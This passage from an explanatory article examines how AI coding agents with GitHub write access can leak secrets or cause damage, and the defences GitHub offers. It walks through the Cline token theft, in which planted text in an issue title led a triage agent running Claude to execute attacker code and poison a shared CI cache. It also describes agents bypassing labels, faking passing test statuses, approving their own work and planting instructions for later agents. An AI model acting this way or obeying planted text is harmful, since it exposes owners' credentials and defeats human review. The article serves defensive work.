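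The labels also last as long as the conversation. If the agent reads one private file in the morning and continues the same session in the afternoon, it still can't write to Q after reading an issue there. The developer can start a new session, but that discards the accumulated context.

Microsoft's software for building agents can reduce this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model and having a second model, which Microsoft calls quarantined, extract specific information from that text. When sorting bug reports, for instance, the second model might return only "crash" or "feature request". The main conversation stays trusted because it never includes the report. This approach needs an extra model request, and it works poorly when the main model has to see the full report to fix the bug.

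Microsoft says its earlier research showed that such labels reduce the need for human approval. Its article on these prototypes gives no figures for how many tasks agents complete or how many attacks succeed, so it is hard to judge how much the rule hinders ordinary coding work. The argument that the rule stops leaks is based on its design, not on a test, and holds only if the labels are correct and every tool call goes through the check.

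Few tools meet that second condition so far. The GitHub MCP server can attach labels to its results, but it leaves enforcement to other software, and a host that doesn't support the labels ignores them. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, can enforce the policy as an experimental feature, but only for selected tools from the GitHub server. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to other servers, but someone has to write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool.

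Developers often keep copies of private repositories on their machines, and a coding agent can read those copies without contacting GitHub. Unless the host labels the files as private, the agent can put their contents in a public pull request without breaking the rule. It can also bypass the MCP server by pushing a branch to Q with the developer's own Git login.

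## Write access to a repository and the automation it starts

Pushing a branch can start a CI run with credentials the agent doesn't have, and restricting the agent's token to one repository doesn't limit those credentials. GitHub warns in its security guidance that CI tools offer "remote code execution as a service".

GitHub Actions is GitHub's CI system. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists what to run and which events start it, such as a push, a pull request or a new issue. The repository's owners give GitHub the credentials their workflows need, and GitHub stores them as "secrets". These might include a key for deploying to a cloud provider or a token for publishing new versions of a package.

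### How Cline lost its publishing token

In February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The theft probably began with another agent, which the Cline project used to sort incoming issues.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the project added the sorting workflow on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude on every new issue, with access to a shell, and any GitHub user could start it. The security researcher adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens:

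1. The attacker opens an issue with planted text in its title, and Claude runs the attacker's code on the CI machine.
2. That code replaces files in a cache shared by the repository's workflows, which use it to avoid downloading the same dependencies on every run.
3. The nightly release workflow, which publishes a test version of Cline, loads the altered files and runs them.
4. The altered files copy the publishing tokens that the nightly workflow holds.

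The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tie tokens to the publisher, so each token works for all of that publisher's extensions. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and ordinary versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Cline told adnanthekhan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a nightly token could bypass that process by publishing directly.

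adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published the details on 9 February. It removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed one didn't appear on the npm page that Cline used to check its work. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

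The new version differed from the previous one only by a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. The thief could have published malware with the same token. The damage could have been much greater if the thief had used the marketplace tokens before Cline replaced them, because Cline had announced five million installations and many editors update extensions automatically.

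The thief may have come in through the sorting workflow, which adnanthekhan calls the most obvious way in. He found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, but he reproduced only the first step of the attack. He did this on a copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted text in every attempt.

### A narrow token and a shared cache

The sorting workflow had a fairly narrow GitHub token that could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push commits. Cline's audit found no unauthorised changes to the source. The weakness was the cache, which any workflow could write to regardless of its token's permissions.

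The only other credential the workflow held directly was the Anthropic key that paid for Claude. A spending cap on that key would not have affected the release.

GitHub has since closed this route by default. It announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that a run can no longer change the main branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the restriction covers workflows like Cline's. Runs started by a push or a schedule can still write to the cache, so an agent that can push to the main branch could still alter files that a release workflow later loads.

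### Which events expose secrets

Whether a run receives secrets depends on the event that started it. The table combines information from GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and *Compromised runners*. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account.

| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Can the run receive secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Anyone with write access | Yes |
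| Pull request from a branch of the same repository | Anyone with write access | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork | Anyone | No |
| The same, handled by a pull_request_target workflow | Anyone | Yes, but by default it runs only code from the main branch |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | Yes |

Coding agents usually open pull requests from a branch of the same repository. In the bug-fixing task, the agent pushes its branch to the developer's repository and opens a pull request, and CI starts before anyone reviews the code. Suppose the workflow runs the project's tests and gives them the password to a test database. The agent's commit can change the tests, the build script or a dependency, and CI runs the changed version with the password, so the agent's code can use the password without the agent needing permission to read it.

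An agent with write access can cause harm without an attacker. It might write a test that empties every table before it starts, which is harmless with a temporary database on the developer's machine. If CI uses the password for a database that colleagues share, the same test deletes their data.

Planted text could lead the agent to change the test so that it sends the password to another machine. GitHub tries to remove secrets from the logs of each run but warns that this isn't guaranteed to work, and removing them from logs doesn't stop a program from sending them elsewhere. GitHub says that a network firewall for GitHub Actions, in technical preview, logs outgoing traffic but doesn't yet block it.

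An agent that works in a fork avoids most of this, because GitHub withholds secrets from its pull requests and gives their runs a read-only token. But tests that need a secret can't run until someone has reviewed the code. *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, by RunsOn, which sells machines for running CI jobs, suggests that a maintainer then push the reviewed commits to a branch of the main repository. RunsOn also points out that administrators of private repositories can choose to send secrets to forks, which removes the protection.

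GitHub restricts some automated authors within the same repository. Dependabot, its program for updating dependencies, gets a separate set of secrets. Since June 2026, GitHub has also required someone with write access to approve CI runs on pull requests that a workflow opens with its built-in token. Neither restriction applies to an agent that uses a developer's login, because GitHub records the push as the developer's own.

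Workflows that use pull_request_target are meant for jobs such as labelling pull requests from strangers. They become dangerous when they download and run the code in those pull requests, which has enabled several attacks on software projects. GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date to start blocking these workflows by default in public repositories without a policy of their own.

Proposing a change to a public project usually requires no write access. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of its tests.

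### What the permission to edit workflows prevents

On GitHub, adding or updating a workflow file takes a separate permission. For OAuth apps and classic tokens, this is the "workflow" scope.

The separation is useful because a job normally receives only the secrets that its workflow passes to it. Suppose a repository has twelve secrets and its workflow passes two of them to the tests. An agent that can change the tests can read those two. If the agent can also edit workflows, it can add a job that requests all twelve. GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can in effect read every secret configured there.

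The ten other secrets may still be at risk after a merge. If a deployment workflow runs the project's build script with a cloud key, an altered script can access the key as soon as it is on the main branch, even if nobody edited the workflow.

As an exception to the rule, a program without the scope can commit a workflow file if a file with the same path and contents exists on another branch of the repository. If a maintainer fixed an unsafe workflow on the main branch but left the old version on a forgotten branch, an agent could bring the unsafe version back. Deleting old branches or fixing the file on all of them prevents this.

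Each run also gets a built-in GitHub token, which may have permissions that the agent's token lacks. For example, an agent that can't edit issues could push a test that uses the job's token to edit them. GitHub recommends giving this token read access to the code by default and adding permissions only for the jobs that need them. The token expires when the job ends, which limits later misuse but doesn't restrict what the pushed code does during the job.

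In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans to tie secrets to particular branches or workflows and to remove permission to manage secrets from write access. Code on an agent's branch could not access a secret tied to the main branch. Tying the secret only to an approved workflow would protect it less, because that workflow could still run tests the agent had changed.

The risk also depends on which machine runs the job. GitHub's machines start clean for each job, but many companies use their own, where code from one job can leave something behind that affects the next. These machines may also have access to the company's internal network. An agent confined to a sandbox on the developer's laptop can therefore push code that runs outside the sandbox, on a machine with broader access.

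### Instructions for the next agent

Coding agents read instruction files stored in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for several others. A repository can also contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers for the host to connect to. GitHub's workflow scope doesn't cover any of these files, so an agent that can change ordinary code can change them too.

A bad instruction can outlast the session that produced it. An agent might write in a file that later agents read that the payment tests are broken and should be skipped. If someone repairs the tests but leaves the note, later agents keep skipping them. An attacker could use planted text in an issue to get a more harmful line into the same file, and deleting the issue wouldn't remove that line.

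Changing the MCP configuration can do more direct harm. An entry for a local server contains a command that the host runs with the user's permissions. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses servers from a project's configuration file, but a developer who has just pulled the latest version of their team's repository may see little reason to refuse.

These changes can also take effect before a merge. If a review agent opens the branch it is reviewing, it may read that branch's instruction file, including any instruction to approve the change. A team can avoid this by having review agents load their instructions from the main branch.

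GitHub recommends controlling changes to workflow files with a CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for parts of a repository. Teams can also use it to cover agent instructions and MCP configuration. This control works only if the main branch requires approval from code owners. The CODEOWNERS file should also cover itself, or an agent could remove an entry without their approval.

### Overwritten and deleted history

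Write access normally lets an agent force-push, which replaces a branch's history on the server instead of adding to it. An agent may have a good reason to do this, such as tidying its commits before review. But if it force-pushes an outdated copy of a shared branch, it removes other contributors' recent commits from that branch.

GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that people can also use force pushes to delete branches or point them at commits nobody approved.

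Recovery is usually easier than with a database, because every developer's copy of a Git repository normally includes its history. Commits that exist only on the server are at greater risk, such as work that a cloud agent pushed from a temporary machine that no longer exists.

A GitHub branch protection rule blocks force pushes and deletions by default, but only on branches that match the rule. A team could protect the main and release branches and let the agent rewrite only branches whose names begin with "agent/".

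Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default, and so is an agent that uses an administrator's login, but the team can remove this exemption. Protection for private repositories requires a paid plan. Some organisations make branch protection mandatory. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires every repository to protect its main branch, block force pushes and restrict deletions.

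### CI and cloud charges

A model budget doesn't limit CI runs, which can multiply as they did at Pike's startup. Suppose each push starts 20 jobs that take 15 minutes each, and the CI provider charges one cent a minute. Each push then costs $3, so an agent that pushes 30 times overnight would add $90 in CI charges while staying within a $5 model cap.

Branch protection can add to this bill. When a team requires tests to pass before a merge, GitHub's default is that the branch must also be up to date with the main branch. Every merge therefore makes the other open pull requests out of date. If ten agents each have one open and each updates its branch after every merge, the extra runs come to

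9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45.

At $3 each, the 45 extra runs cost $135, compared with $30 for the first ten. Updating only the next pull request in line would reduce the extra runs to nine.

A commit can also change which cloud servers the company rents. Many projects describe their servers in files, and a deployment workflow creates whatever the files specify. The workflow has its own cloud credential, so the agent doesn't need one. If an agent changes the number of machines from 2 to 20 and each costs $1 an hour, the company pays an extra $432 a day.

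A team can set a spending limit with the CI or cloud provider. It can also save money by stopping an older run when the agent pushes to the same branch again, or by running the full tests only when a pull request is ready for review.

### A separate account, and who reviews its work

An agent with its own account doesn't inherit the developer's permissions. The team can give that account fewer permissions, identify the agent's changes in the logs, and disable the account without locking the developer out. GitHub similarly recommends a service account or a deploy key (a key for a single repository) over personal credentials in workflows.

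Giving the agent a separate account can weaken code review, however. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the agent uses the developer's account, somebody else has to approve its work. If the agent has its own account, GitHub counts the developer who gave it the task as another person, and that developer can approve the work alone. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the last person to push, but the developer still qualifies because the agent pushed last.

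The developer who directed the agent is a useful reviewer but may share its mistakes. If the task description was wrong, a change that follows it exactly will look right to the person who wrote it. A team can require two approvals, or require a code owner other than that developer to approve changes to sensitive files.

Other settings determine what an approval covers. Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request and the agent then pushes another commit in response to a comment. Unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss old approvals after new commits, the approval can still count and somebody can merge code that no reviewer has read. UKHSA requires teams to turn this setting on.

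Test results need similar protection. On GitHub, any person or program with write permission can set the status of a required check, so an agent could report that tests passed when they failed or never ran. The team can prevent this by accepting the result only from a specific GitHub App.

All these rules govern what reaches a protected branch, but CI can still run the agent's code with access to secrets when the agent pushes to its own branch.

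### Approval before secrets are released

GitHub offers a separate control for that, called an environment. The team puts a secret, such as a deployment key, in an environment named "production", and only jobs that refer to that environment can get it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, it can also name up to six people or teams as reviewers. The job then waits, without the secret, until one of them approves.

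With this arrangement, a changed test on the agent's branch can't reach the deployment key unless the test job uses the production environment. If the agent edits the workflow to make the job use that environment, the job has to wait for approval.

By default, a listed reviewer can approve a deployment they started. GitHub has an option to prevent this, but when the agent has its own account, the option has the same weakness as code review. Administrators can also bypass the rules by default. If the agent's machine holds a reviewer's login, the agent may be able to approve its own deployment.

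GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* says that on the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories. A small company with private code on the Team plan can instead restrict an environment to certain branches, so that a job on an agent's branch can't get the secret. The company should list those branches by name, because the "protected branches only" option allows every branch if the repository has no protected ones.

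Approval works best when the reviewer can see what will run. It might not have helped Cline, because a maintainer asked to approve the nightly release would have seen a routine build of legitimate code. The altered files were in the cache. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, about a similar attack, says that altered cache entries look the same as legitimate ones in GitHub's list. Both Cline and adnanthekhan concluded that workflows with publishing credentials shouldn't use a shared cache.

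### Short-lived credentials for deployment

A workflow can also publish or deploy without a permanent secret. It uses OIDC, the identity standard involved in the Railway breach, to prove to the receiving service which repository and workflow the request comes from. The service then issues a short-lived credential. Cline now publishes to npm only this way.

This would have stopped the release on 17 February, because the thief depended on a token that still worked more than a week after Cline tried to revoke it. But adding the new method isn't enough if the old tokens remain valid, so Plate advises package maintainers to also turn off publishing through traditional tokens.

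Short-lived credentials don't stop code running inside the release workflow from publishing a package before the credentials expire. The package may even look trustworthy, because workflows can attach an attestation, a signed record of where and how they built it. In the attack that trackr.live describes, the attestation was genuine because the attacker had tampered with the build from inside.

npm therefore offers a further step, called staged publishing, since May 2026. According to GitHub, which runs npm, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A stolen publishing token alone is then not enough to release anything. Maintainers have to turn this on, and someone has to be available for every release.

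Other changes reduce the damage after a bad release. Version 12 of npm stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them, which would have blocked the script in Cline's unauthorised version. Dependabot now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates. The unauthorised version was current for only eight hours, so a project that relied on Dependabot for updates would have skipped it. The delay doesn't help someone who installs the latest version directly.

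### Can reviewers keep up?

Many of these defences depend on people reading what agents produce, but agents can produce more than people can read. Suppose five developers each direct agents that open eight pull requests a day. If a careful review takes half an hour, the forty pull requests take 20 hours to review, or four hours a day for each developer. Five-minute reviews would reduce the total to 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the reviewers would miss much more.

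The Cline case gives some support to this objection. The project introduced its sorting agent to reduce the maintainers' workload, and a warning about the agent then went unanswered for 39 days. The case involves only one overstretched project and doesn't show how well people review code written by agents, but it does show that handing work to another agent can give attackers a new way in.

A team can reserve careful review for the changes that could do the most harm, such as those to workflows, build scripts, dependencies, agent instructions and MCP configuration. This helps, but a harmful change can also be in an ordinary test, which CI runs too. The team can also limit how many pull requests an agent may have open at once, but the agent must then wait for reviewers, and the team loses some of the speed it wanted.

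Limiting what an unreviewed change can reach is more reliable than review, because it works even when reviewers fall behind. If tests on an agent's branch run without valuable secrets, a line that reviewers miss does less damage before the merge. GitHub also lets owners restrict who can start workflows, a feature that is now generally available. GitHub gives the example of letting only maintainers start sensitive workflows by hand, which would keep an agent with ordinary write access from starting a deployment that way.

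A second model can review every change and may catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. But it reads the same pull request, so planted text can mislead it too. If its approval counts towards the number required for a merge, a change that no person has read could reach the main branch and the deployment credentials available there.
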